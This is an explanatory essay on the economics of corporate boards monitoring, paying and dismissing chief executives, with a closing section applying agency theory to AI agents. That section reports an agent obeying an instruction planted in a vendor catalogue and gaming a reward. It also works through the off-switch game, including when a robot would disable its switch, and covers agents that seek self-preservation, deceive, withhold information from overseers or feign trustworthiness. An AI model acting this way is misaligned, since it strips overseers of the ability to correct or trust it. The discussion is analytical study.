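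Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues find that a board may do well to allow a project that is expected to lose money if it would reveal the executive's ability, which the board could not otherwise discover. Suppose the project would lose 0.2 on average. If the executive is new and equally likely to have high or low ability, the information is worth 0.5, so the board should allow the project. If the chance of high ability is 9/10, the information is worth only 0.1, and the board should refuse. This could help explain why boards rarely give new chief executives less freedom than experienced ones.

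### Why success weakens the board

A chief executive who has done well can use that success to escape further scrutiny. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models this process. The board sees an initial period of results and revises its opinion of the executive. It can then dismiss the executive, or negotiate over salary and who will fill vacancies on the board. Next, the board decides whether to work to get more evidence of the executive's ability. If it does, it decides again whether to keep the executive.

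Directors find it more unpleasant to investigate an executive they have close ties to, so a less independent board is less likely to do so. The executive values being in charge as well as the salary, and therefore wants a less independent board. An executive who seems better than any likely successor has the bargaining power to get one.

A slightly friendlier board can benefit such an executive at less cost to the board than extra salary, which costs a full dollar for every dollar of benefit. This is because the board starts with the composition it considers best, and a small move away from that does little harm. Suppose a move of d steps towards a friendlier board costs the board the equivalent of d² million dollars and is worth d million to the executive. A tenth of a step then costs the board $10,000 and is worth $100,000 to the executive. Up to half a step, each extra dollar of benefit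 costs the board less in lost independence than in salary. An executive strong enough to demand an extra $1 million of benefit would therefore get half a step, worth $500,000, and another $500,000 in salary.

The option example suggests another reason for a board to give up some of its ability to investigate the executive. Good results halved the value of information about the executive, so the board loses less by giving up that ability. A weak board alongside a successful executive may therefore be the result of a reasonable bargain.

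The model assumes that the executive's ability is fixed, and the bargain looks worse if the executive's suitability can change. A board that became friendlier while the business was simple may be slow to act when new technology requires different skills, and by then the executive may be entrenched. The argument also assumes that the executive has some influence over nominations. If stock-exchange rules fix the number of independent directors, a strong executive has to take more of the gains in money.

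Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, estimated a model in which boards learn about the chief executive's ability and bargain over pay, and found that most of what the two sides bargain over ends up in the executive's pay. This suggests that executives take most of their gains in money, and that lost board independence is a smaller part of the bargain than Hermalin and Weisbach's reasoning implies, though it does not rule out such a loss.

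### Diligent boards, outside hires and higher pay

A board that monitors closely can take more risks in hiring, because it is more likely to discover a mistake and correct it. Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, uses this idea to connect several trends since the 1970s. Boards had more outside directors and hired more chief executives from outside the company. They also dismissed chief executives more often and paid them more.

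Suppose a board knows from years of observation that an internal candidate is worth 0.2. An external candidate is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, which averages to 0, and a later replacement would also be worth 0. After hiring the external candidate, the board has a probability m of discovering their ability and replacing them if they are worth −1, so it expects 0.5m from hiring them. A lax board with m = 0.2 expects only 0.1 and promotes the internal candidate. A diligent board with m = 0.8 expects 0.4 and hires the external candidate, who is worth less on average but has more potential.

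The diligent board also has a 40% chance of dismissing its choice early, while the lax board keeps the internal candidate. Closer monitoring therefore shortens tenures, because the board discovers more of its mistakes and hires people it knows less about.

An executive who values the job at $5 million beyond the salary would want about $2 million more in pay to accept a 40% risk of losing it. Closer monitoring also makes the executive work harder because, as in the career-concerns model, effort improves the evidence of ability the board looks for. The executive would want higher pay for this extra work too.

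Hermalin shows that, at any given time, pay can be highest at companies with lax boards, even while closer monitoring across all companies pushes up pay in general. A lax board is unlikely to discover that it has chosen badly, so it has more reason to want a proven star, and stars are expensive. Bebchuk and Fried regard high pay at a company with a weak board as a sign of managerial power, but it could also reflect this preference for proven stars.

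The prediction that outsiders have shorter tenures depends on who the candidates are. If only exceptional outsiders beat internal candidates, they may be less likely to be dismissed than executives promoted from within. The trends also have a rival explanation that doesn't involve boards. Murphy and Zábojník argue that general management skills have become more valuable compared with knowledge of a particular company. That change alone would lead companies to hire more outsiders and pay them more.

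### When monitoring costs advice

A board learns much of what it knows about strategy from the chief executive, so monitoring harder does not always give it more information. Directors also advise the executive, and they advise better if they know what the executive knows. Adams and Ferreira (2003), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, examine what happens when directors can also dismiss the executive they advise.

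In this model, the company is considering a major investment, such as entering a new market. The directors know about the industry, and the executive knows something about the company's position, such as its access to distributors. If the executive shares this information, the board can recommend the right decision. But the board may later investigate the company's position, and if it knows what the executive believed, it can see whether the executive was right. Because abler executives judge more accurately, a mistake suggests that the executive is less able.

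Suppose that sharing information with the board would raise the company's value by $50 million through better advice. An executive who owns 1% of the company would gain $500,000. If the board is certain to monitor, sharing also raises the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points. The job is worth $6 million to the executive, so the expected loss is $1.2 million. The executive recovers $200,000 of this as a shareholder, because the board makes better decisions about whom to keep. The net loss of $1 million exceeds the gain from advice, so the executive does not share the information. If the board monitors only half the time, the net loss falls to $500,000, which equals the gain from advice, and the executive is just willing to share.

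Suppose also that certain monitoring is worth $40 million to shareholders if the board lacks the executive's information and $60 million if the board has it. The table gives the value of several arrangements, in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Executive shares information? | Advice | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One board, certain to monitor | No | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| One board, monitors half the time | Yes | 50 | 30 | 80 |
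| Separate boards for advice and monitoring | With the advisers only | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| One board, certain to monitor; executive owns 2% | Yes | 50 | 60 | 110 |

A single board doubles its value to shareholders by monitoring half the time. Adams and Ferreira call a board friendly if it monitors less than it would otherwise like, to encourage the executive to share information. The board should not be friendlier than necessary. If it monitored only a quarter of the time, the executive would share no more than when monitored half the time, and the total value to shareholders would fall to $65 million.

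The argument fails if the executive owns enough shares. An executive who owns 2% gains $1 million from the advice and discloses information even if the board is certain to monitor. The argument also fails if the advice is worth little. If better advice would add only $5 million, an executive who owns 1% would disclose information only if the board monitored at most 5% of the time. Advice and monitoring together would then be worth $8 million, so the board should monitor fully and do without the information.

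A friendly board must also convince the executive that it will restrain its monitoring. Once the executive has shared information, monitoring is worth more, and the board wants to do more of it. Shareholders can address this by choosing directors who dislike investigating, and a board can limit itself by scheduling its committee meetings in advance. Only 5.5% of the large American companies that Adams and Ferreira studied held a special board meeting during the year.

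Adams and Ferreira's model implies that monitoring first falls and then rises as the executive's stake grows. With a tiny stake, the board gives up on getting information from the executive and monitors hard. With a moderate stake, it is friendly and monitors less, and with a large one it can monitor as much as it likes. Among 358 large companies in 1998, the proportion of outside directors roughly followed this pattern. But companies choose both their directors and the executive's stake, and Adams and Ferreira claim only that the data do not contradict the model.

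They published a different version in 2007, which Adams and colleagues describe. In this version, the executive fears interference, not dismissal. The executive wants larger projects than shareholders do, and the board can work out the right size only if the executive tells it about the project. If the board were certain to make the decision, the executive would tell it everything, because an uninformed board might choose a size that suits nobody. The difficulty arises when the board makes the decision only some of the time.

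A board that knows the right size for a project gains more by taking over the decision, because otherwise it can only advise the executive, who does not fully trust directors with a reason to understate that size. An executive who dislikes losing control can therefore discourage the board from taking over by keeping it ignorant. The best board is the most independent one with which the executive will still share information. If the executive wanted the same size of project as the shareholders, the board would have no reason to take over, so the executive could share information without losing control.

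### Splitting advice from monitoring

Germany and several other European countries have two-tier boards, in which a management board runs the company and a supervisory board oversees it. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the management board advises the chief executive, but only the supervisory board can dismiss the executive, who can therefore speak openly to the advisers. In the table, this arrangement is worth $90 million, more than the friendly single board. It is worth less than a single board whose executive owns 2%, because the supervisors do not have the executive's information.

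Dividing advice and supervision between two boards works only if the boards keep some things from each other. If the advisers told the supervisors everything, the executive would be as cautious with them as with a single board. In this model, advisers would have less information if supervisors learned more, although a common criticism of German boards is that managers tell supervisors too little.

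Rules that require more independent directors can make the executive less open with a single board, but not with a separate supervisory board, because the executive was not confiding in it anyway. Graziano and Luporini suggest another advantage of separation for companies with one large shareholder. That shareholder may be the only one willing to put effort into monitoring, but may also favour strategies that benefit its other businesses. On a supervisory board with no say over strategy, it can monitor without steering the company.

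Adams and Ferreira's model separates advice from monitoring more cleanly than companies usually do. A German supervisory board may also have views on strategy, and an American company can separate the roles to some extent by using consultants for advice and committees for monitoring. If companies can choose between one board and two, an executive may press for two even when one would be better for shareholders, because dismissal may be less likely under two boards.

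### Effort, initiative and the power to dismiss

A powerful board can discourage an executive's effort even if it always has enough information. In a model by Almazan and Suarez (2003), this happens because the board can renegotiate the executive's pay after the executive has done the work. The following numbers fit a simplified version of the model by Adams and colleagues.

Suppose the job is worth $10 million to the chief executive, in pay and enjoyment together. The executive can raise the company's value from $100 million to $120 million by putting in extra effort that costs them $1 million. There is also a 20% chance of a new opportunity that would make the company worth $120 million, but only under a different chief executive.

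A strong board can dismiss the executive whenever it likes. If the opportunity comes up, the board threatens dismissal and takes back the whole $10 million, whether or not the executive made the effort. If the opportunity does not come up, the executive keeps the $10 million either way. The executive therefore gains nothing from effort, and the company is worth $104 million on average.

A weak board can dismiss the executive only if the alternative is clearly better. An executive who made the effort is as good as the alternative and keeps the job. Without the effort, the executive has a 20% chance of losing the job, at an expected cost of $2 million, which is a good reason to spend $1 million on the effort. The company is then worth $120 million. Shareholders gain $16 million from having a weak board and lose only the $2 million that a strong board would have saved on pay.

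This result depends on how often better opportunities come up. If the chance were 5%, the executive would risk only $500,000 by not making the effort, and a weak board would not motivate them either. If it were 90%, the effort would rarely matter, and a strong board would save so much on pay that shareholders would prefer it. The board could also give the executive shares that it cannot take back. In the original example, effort raises the company's expected value by $16 million under a strong board, so a stake of more than 6.25% would be enough to motivate the effort. However, a weak board may get the same effort at a lower cost than such a large stake.

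Aghion and Tirole (1997) make a related argument about initiative, which Adams and Ferreira cite as a forerunner of their own. People look less hard for good ideas if their superior is likely to overrule them. In a simple version, a project that the board finds for itself is worth 1 to shareholders. One that the executive finds is worth 0.8, because it partly serves the executive's own tastes. If the board finds a project with probability E, it overrules the executive. The executive's own project therefore goes ahead only if the board has found nothing, and with a suitable cost of effort the executive finds one with probability 1 − E. Shareholders expect:

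E + 0.8(1 − E)²

A board that never looks for projects itself gets 0.8. If it looks and finds one half the time, it gets only 0.7, even ignoring the effort of looking, because the executive then finds one only half the time too. A board that always found the best project would get 1 and have little need for a chief executive, but part-time directors are unlikely to come close to that.

The conclusion reverses if the executive's ideas are poor enough. When the board finds a project half the time, leaving the executive alone is better only if the executive's projects are worth more than two-thirds as much as the board's. The board must also be able to keep its promise not to interfere, because it will want to overrule the executive once it has a better idea. Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997) apply the same reasoning to shareholders. When ownership is concentrated, a large shareholder who monitors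 closely gains control, but managers show less initiative.

The executive may also know things that bear on whether they should stay. Inderst and Müller (2008) study a board that needs this information to decide whether to replace the executive. Suppose an executive knows that the company would do better under someone else, but keeping quiet and staying is worth $10 million to them. The board has to offer at least $10 million in severance to make them admit it. An executive with good prospects might then take the severance too, so the board also has to pay more to those who stay. Inderst and Müller find that boards still replace too few executives, because the information is so expensive. Severance in this model pays for an honest admission, even though it can look like a reward for failure. If the board could learn the same thing from auditors or better accounts, it would have less need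 to pay for it.

### Directors as a group

All of these models treat the board as one person, but directors form their opinions separately and may keep them to themselves. In Warther's (1998) model, each director has private evidence about the executive, and a director who speaks against the executive may lose their seat if most of the others disagree.

Suppose a director's shares would gain $10,000 if the board replaced a poor executive. The director's seat is worth $200,000 in future fees and status, and the director will lose it if they raise the matter without majority support. If nobody else will raise it, speaking up is worthwhile only if the chance of majority support is above 95%. Every director could have damaging evidence and still say nothing because none knows what the others have seen, and their silence may then look like confidence in the executive.

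The chance of support a director needs before objecting falls to 50% if their shares would gain $200,000 instead. It also falls if the chief executive has no say in who keeps a board seat, or if other companies value directors willing to object. The directors could compare their evidence in a meeting without the chief executive, but this helps only if nobody tells the chief executive what was said.

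Managers who sit on the board could in principle tell the outside directors about a chief executive's mistakes. Raheja (2005) builds a model on this threat. Adams and colleagues are sceptical, because subordinates very rarely turn against a chief executive and whistle-blowers tend to suffer for speaking up. Sherron Watkins, who raised the alarm at Enron, took her concerns to the chief executive rather than the outside directors.

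Even directors with nothing to fear may leave the work to each other. In the free-riding model described earlier, the best total effort for four directors as a group is 4, but they supply only 2 if γ = 2 and 1/4 if γ = 0.5.

This is still optimistic, because the model assumes that the directors together receive the whole benefit of their work. If four directors together own 1% of the company, each receives a quarter of 1% of the benefit. With γ = 2, their total effort falls from 2 to 0.2, and with γ = 0.5 it falls almost to zero. In this example, the directors' small stakes reduce effort more than the size of the board does.

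An obvious remedy is to pay directors in shares. In this model, doubling every director's stake raises total effort by about 41% if γ = 2 and quadruples it if γ = 0.5. More American companies began paying directors this way during the 1990s. Hermalin cites surveys in which 6% of companies granted shares to outside directors and 14% granted them options in 1989, and 84% used some form of share-based pay by 1997.

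Directors usually set the chief executive's pay as well as monitoring the executive. Kumar and Sivaramakrishnan (2008), in *Who Monitors the Monitor?*, model directors who do both jobs and need incentives of their own. They find that directors who depend less on the chief executive may write better pay contracts but monitor less, so a more independent board is not necessarily better for shareholders. Shareholders who pay directors to be diligent therefore have to consider which job the directors will put their effort into.

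### How adversarial monitoring has to be

An investigation into ability threatens only an executive whose job is otherwise safe. In the option example, an executive with a 3/4 chance of high ability keeps the job if there is no investigation, and has a 1/4 chance of losing it if an investigation reveals the truth. An executive with only a 1/4 chance of high ability would lose the job without an investigation, and has a 1/4 chance of keeping it with one. The information is worth 0.25 to the board in both cases, but the secure executive should resist the investigation and the one in trouble should welcome it. These incentives exist even if both executives are honest and don't know their own ability.

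How strictly a board should monitor also depends on where its information comes from. An external auditor can check expenses and accounts without the executive's cooperation, so a board loses little advice by being strict about them. The Aghion and Tirole argument is no reason to be lenient about perks either, since shareholders gain nothing from an executive's initiative in finding new ones. Strategy is different because directors need the executive's own view of the company's prospects, and an executive who expects the board to use that view as evidence against them may not share it.

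The case for a friendly board is therefore strongest when only the executive has the information, the advice is valuable and the executive's stake is small. Adams and colleagues point out that even then, a board would not need to be lenient if it could commit in advance to how it would use what it learned, or pay the executive enough for the information. In Gan and Li's model, the fixed salary for disclosing a good plan is such a payment. A board that can neither commit nor pay enough may do better by monitoring less, but it will then keep some poor executives.

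Directors may also be lenient with an executive to keep their seats or to avoid unpleasantness, which does not benefit shareholders. Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing such a board from one that is lenient so that it will be better informed.

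## Whether the theory carries over to an artificial agent

The models of pay, monitoring and dismissal assume that the agent is a person who wants money, finds some work unpleasant and would rather keep the job. Companies now also delegate work to AI agents, which are computer programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. An AI agent may order supplies, deal with customers or write software, with some discretion over how to do so. It draws no salary and has no career, so remedies that work on a chief executive may not work on it.

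### Incentive pay

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent because the agent has no interests of its own. It does not prefer leisure to work or want a grander office. Agency costs remain, however, because the people who delegate the task cannot write down everything they want, the agent uses information they never see, and they observe its results but not its steps.

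In one example, a manufacturer lets an AI agent reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone reviews its work. The agent gains nothing from this, so a bonus would not have prevented it.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) adds that incentive pay often addresses the wrong problem. It is meant for people who could serve the principal but would rather not, whereas an AI agent may lack the competence, as when a customer-service agent misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation. Programming the agent to care about its own money could make matters worse by creating the conflict of interest that incentive pay is supposed to reduce.

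But developers do use something similar to pay. They often train an AI system with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and adjust the system until it scores well. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this formula to a contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every circumstance and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Designers of reward functions also fail to foresee circumstances, and they do not know how to score some goals.

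OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It scored highly by circling around targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps between the reward and the intended goal as routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose designers would need to define the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

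The two positions are compatible, because money influences someone who already has goals, while a reward function shapes what the system does in the first place. A reward function also avoids the main cost in the linear contract, because a system that is indifferent to risk needs no extra pay for bearing it. The best share of output to give the system is then 100%, which economists call selling the firm to the agent. For a system that labels photographs on a social network, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that this arrangement could mean rewarding the system for the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage as well as for correct labels.

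Indifference to risk does not solve the several-task problem, because a company still cannot measure everything it cares about. A self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may neglect courtesy to other drivers, so its designers might do better to reward speed less.

Human contracts have gaps too, but law and custom fill many of them. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and someone later puts a vase in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A fixed rule against breaking things would not be enough, because breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes contained urgent medical supplies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out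 what a community's norms require in a new situation. Boards rely on such norms whenever they hire a chief executive, since no employment contract lists everything the executive should not do.

The claim that AI agents have no interests of their own is disputed. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that agents built on language models can acquire goals such as self-preservation and deceive people in pursuit of them. If so, agency theory applies to them more directly. A system that seeks to keep running would be harder to dismiss, and pay would still be a weak remedy because the system may have no use for money.

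### Dismissal and the off switch

Switching off an AI agent is the nearest equivalent to dismissing a chief executive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to prevent being switched off. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but the robot is uncertain what that is.

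Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's decision provides information that it lacks. A board gains from investigating an executive's ability for the same reason.

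Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is less than 2 if e is above 0.4, and the robot then does better to disable the switch and act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

More generally, if the action is good with probability p, acting immediately is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). A robot that would otherwise act should therefore wait only if the person's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p, the robot's error rate when it acts alone.

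| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A more capable system therefore has less reason to accept correction, unless its overseers improve too. A system that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, and loses if the person makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds a similar result in a model where the person first communicates a preference and the robot estimates its strength. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

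A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who misjudges an action worth 10 about 12% of the time would misjudge one worth 1 about 45% of the time. They also let the action's value vary continuously, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then:

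σ²s − |μ|c

Here, s is how much the chance of approval rises, on average, with each extra unit of value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The |μ|c term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The σ²s term is what it gains because the person overrules bad actions more often than good ones.

Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but it may then wait when acting would be better. Suppose the true chance of a good action is 60% and the person errs 45% of the time. Acting immediately is worth 2 and waiting only 1.5. A robot programmed to put the chance at 50% would still wait, losing 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this kind of loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

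A human executive has a further reason to resist a review. Suppose the action is a strategy worth plus or minus $10 million to the company, with the same probabilities, and the board will dismiss the executive if it finds that the strategy is bad. A reliable review raises the company's expected value by $4 million. An executive who owns 1% of the company gains $40,000 but has a 40% chance of losing a job worth, say, $5 million, which is an expected loss of $2 million. The executive would have to own half the company to break even. The robot in the game would accept the review without owning any of the company, because it places no value on keeping its job.

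A machine with a fixed objective can resist being switched off even if it doesn't value its job for its own sake, because being switched off will usually prevent it from achieving that objective. As Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's objective is to serve the person. It shows how such a robot would behave, but not how to build one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a robot with other ways to learn what the person wants might disable the switch first and use those instead.

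Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people might have to compensate a powerful system to get it to accept changes to its reward function. Severance pay similarly compensates an executive who would otherwise hide a reason to be replaced. The original reward function would affect how much compensation the system required, so designers should consider later changes when they first design it.

Kolt points out that switching off an AI agent could also cause large losses if a company depends on it, as Market Basket depended on Demoulas. If the company then restarts the same model, it gets the same flaws, unlike a board that replaces its chief executive with a different person.

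### Monitoring at speed and scale

A chief executive makes a few major decisions a year that the board can examine one by one. Kolt argues that AI agents are harder to monitor because they may act faster and in far greater numbers than people can follow. The agents' decisions can be hard to explain or predict, and some tasks, such as running an online shop, have no clear standard of good performance. If people have to check everything, the company loses much of the benefit of delegating.

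Darapaneni and colleagues give a simple model of how much to check. Suppose a company lets an AI agent take a share a of its actions without review, and reviewing one action costs $1. An unreviewed action causes expected harm of $0.40 × (1 + 1.5a), which rises with a because mistakes that nobody catches lead to others. The average cost per action is:

(1 − a) + 0.40a(1 + 1.5a)

Reviewing every action or none costs $1 per action. Reviewing half costs $0.85, the minimum. If the initial harm were $1 or more, the company should review everything. These figures are invented, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated the real ones. A company that chooses how much to review based on convenience therefore has little idea whether it is close to the best level.

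Companies can use other AI agents as monitors, which would solve the problem of speed. But Kolt warns that the monitors may have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and that a failure would do more damage if people relied on them. Long chains of delegation also lose information. If each AI agent in a chain has a 3% chance of losing the user's original intention, a chain of five loses it about 14% of the time and a chain of ten about 26%. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that at least one agent in the chain check its work against an independent source.

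In other respects, AI agents are easier to monitor than executives. A company can record everything an agent does and read the intermediate reasoning it writes, though Kolt cautions that this text may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Researchers can also run experiments on an AI agent that they could not run on a person.

Adams and Ferreira's case for a friendly board is also weaker for an artificial agent, because it rests on the executive's fear of dismissal. If the job is worth nothing to the agent, the board can monitor it fully without losing the information it needs to give advice. This holds only if the agent has not acquired a goal it could not achieve if switched off.

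A system with such a goal might base its behavior on what it expects its overseers to know. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw this point from Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to decide effectively. A person with an off switch but no information has only formal authority. A system that resisted correction could leave the switch untouched and withhold the information that would lead someone to press it.

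Kolt proposes three principles for governing AI agents: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means agents should consider people other than their users. An agent that serves its user perfectly could still discriminate unfairly between customers or buy from polluting suppliers. For visibility, Kolt supports continuous tracking, logs of an agent's actions, identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, and outside auditors' access to the underlying model's code and training data.

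Liability would make the people and companies that build, supply or use an AI agent pay for the harm it does. Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to compensate the victims. This restores financial incentives by applying them to people and companies, which do respond to money. But if users were liable only for agents they closely controlled, they could reduce their liability by supervising less. If specialised agents had to meet a higher standard than general ones, the best-resourced developers might avoid building them.

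### Whether more capable agents cause more trouble

The off-switch game suggests that a capable agent has less reason to defer, but not that its principal will be worse off overall. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the principal could be much worse off, and described two ways this could happen. In the first, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might increase profits by manipulating customers. People would correct the measures for a while, but eventually this would become too complicated for them.

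The other danger is that training produces systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. If overseers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed trustworthy, they would also reward systems that were good at appearing trustworthy. These systems might remain useful and stop cooperating only once people could no longer recover from losing control of them.

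The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on agency gives little support for such fears. An agency rent is the extra an agent earns because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson accepts that these rents may grow as agents do more valuable work, but expects the principal's gains to grow too. Economists have found that agency problems are worse when actions are hidden, results are noisy or agents can easily coordinate, but have not found that greater intelligence makes them worse. The agents in their models are usually perfectly rational, yet earn only modest rents.

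Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers. It is far from obvious that the child would be better off with less capable ones. Hanson therefore thinks people who expect disaster from AI agents need to show what makes these agents so different from human ones.

This is a good reason not to equate intelligence with disloyalty, but the models Hanson relies on leave out much of what Christiano fears. They generally assume that the principal is as rational as the agent and knows which actions the agent can take. A model with these assumptions cannot show how likely a more capable agent is to find a harmful action that the principal missed. Economists could add such an action to a model, but the harm would then follow directly from that assumption.

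The models also usually assume that a court or some other institution will enforce the contract. The young monarch needs this protection too. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne as Richard III. The problem was more that nobody could make Richard keep to his role than that he was clever.

Standard measures of agency cost may also miss the harm Christiano describes. An AI agent could do its assigned work well, earn an ordinary rent and later use the influence it had gained against people's interests. The rent measures what the agent gains from the task, not what it later does with those gains. So agency theory neither supports Christiano's prediction nor gives much reason to dismiss it. It is more useful for identifying conditions that would make harm more likely, such as hidden actions and weak enforcement.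 Hanson also argued that it was too early to work on the problem before knowing what powerful AI would be like, but that objection is weaker now that companies use AI agents.

### What directors must decide and supervise

A company's directors remain responsible for any decision to delegate work to AI agents. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whether, when and how to use AI is a question of strategy and therefore for the board, even if the company has a chief information officer or an AI ethics committee. Directors in common-law countries must make that decision in the best interests of the company. This long-standing duty is broad enough to cover new technology, but courts rarely enforce it.

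Directors have wide discretion to replace employees with AI agents. If the law equates the company's interests with those of its shareholders, they can justify doing so by pointing to lower costs. The article finds more room for employees' interests in the company law of the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and India, but employees have very little power anywhere to enforce directors' duties. It advises boards to consult staff and offer retraining where possible, partly because a badly handled change can damage a company's reputation.

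Delaware's duty of oversight also requires directors to supervise what they have delegated. A board that let AI agents handle food safety with no way for reports of problems to reach the directors would probably be as exposed to liability as Blue Bell's was.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in certain contexts. Darapaneni and colleagues also read the EU's data protection law as requiring human review of every automated decision that has a legal effect on someone, whatever the review costs.

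Some directors already use AI to summarise board papers and suggest challenging questions for management. This could help part-time directors who face hundreds of pages before a meeting, but they still have to inform themselves and make up their own minds. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees, board committees and suitable outside experts. An AI system is none of these people, so directors who rely on an unchecked AI summary may not have the same protection.

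A few companies have announced senior positions for AI systems. Romanova (2025), in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, traces the practice to 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi has a system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting observer, and the Chinese company NetDragon Websoft named a system called Tang Yu as a chief executive. These titles do not show how much authority the systems have. An AI system cannot be a director in Delaware, because the state's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person.

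Romanova wants AI systems to make some board decisions on their own, and says that no country has passed laws on how they should operate in corporate governance. Romanova proposes writing a separate body of law for them in a form that computers can apply, and training them on artificial data designed to reflect legal and ethical rules. One part of the prototype looks for manipulation of subsidiaries' value, using invented data modelled on Enron.

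Unlike human directors, an AI system on a board would have no fees or friendships to lose by criticising the chief executive, and it could read every document the company gave it. However, someone has to choose the system, set its objective and decide which documents it receives. If the chief executive's staff do this, the system may be no more independent than a director the chief executive picked.

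## Company records on pay, shareholdings and performance

Large American companies disclose their chief executives' pay and shareholdings, so economists can compare the theory of incentive pay with decades of records. These records show fairly clearly how much an executive's wealth depends on the share price. It is harder to tell why pay is so high, or whether larger shareholdings make companies more valuable.

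### How much executives share in gains and losses

Murphy later recalled finding in the early 1980s that executives' pay rose reliably when their companies did well, but his colleague Michael Jensen kept asking whether it rose enough to matter. To answer this, Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, measured what they called pay-performance sensitivity, the change in a chief executive's wealth for a given change in shareholders' wealth. They studied large listed American companies from 1974 to 1986. For each executive, they combined changes in pay, gains and losses on shares and options, and the income at risk if poor results led to dismissal. They found that the chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth.

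This gives a chief executive the same incentive as a flat salary plus 0.325% of the company's shares. In *CEO Incentives* (1990), an article for managers, Jensen and Murphy added that chief executives' pay varied no more than ordinary employees' pay. They concluded that companies paid their chief executives like bureaucrats.

Jensen and Murphy thought politics was the most likely reason. Politicians, unions and the press object to very large payouts, so boards may hold back the rewards for excellent results. As evidence, they noted that the level of pay and its link to performance had both fallen since the 1930s. This evidence is weak because much else changed over those fifty years, including the size of companies.

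Hall and Liebman (1997), in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, replied that incentives were much stronger than this suggested. They used records from the largest American companies between 1980 and 1994, and counted gains and losses on an executive's shares and options as part of pay. According to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *CEO Pay is Linked to Firm Performance Via Stock Options* (1998), a 1% rise in a company's value was associated with a 1.2% rise in pay in 1980 and 3.9% in 1994. Earlier estimates that ignored shares and options had put the figure at about 0.1%.

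The two sides disagreed more about how to measure incentives than about the facts. Jensen and Murphy looked at the percentage of the company an executive effectively owned, while Hall and Liebman stressed the dollar value of that stake. *Executive Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter, 2017) gives both figures for 2014. The stakes in the table include options, weighted by how much their value moves with the share price. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies.

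| Companies | Median stake | Median value of stake | Loss to the executive from a $10 million jet | Gain to the executive if the company's value rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.34% | $67 million | $34,000 | $6.7 million |
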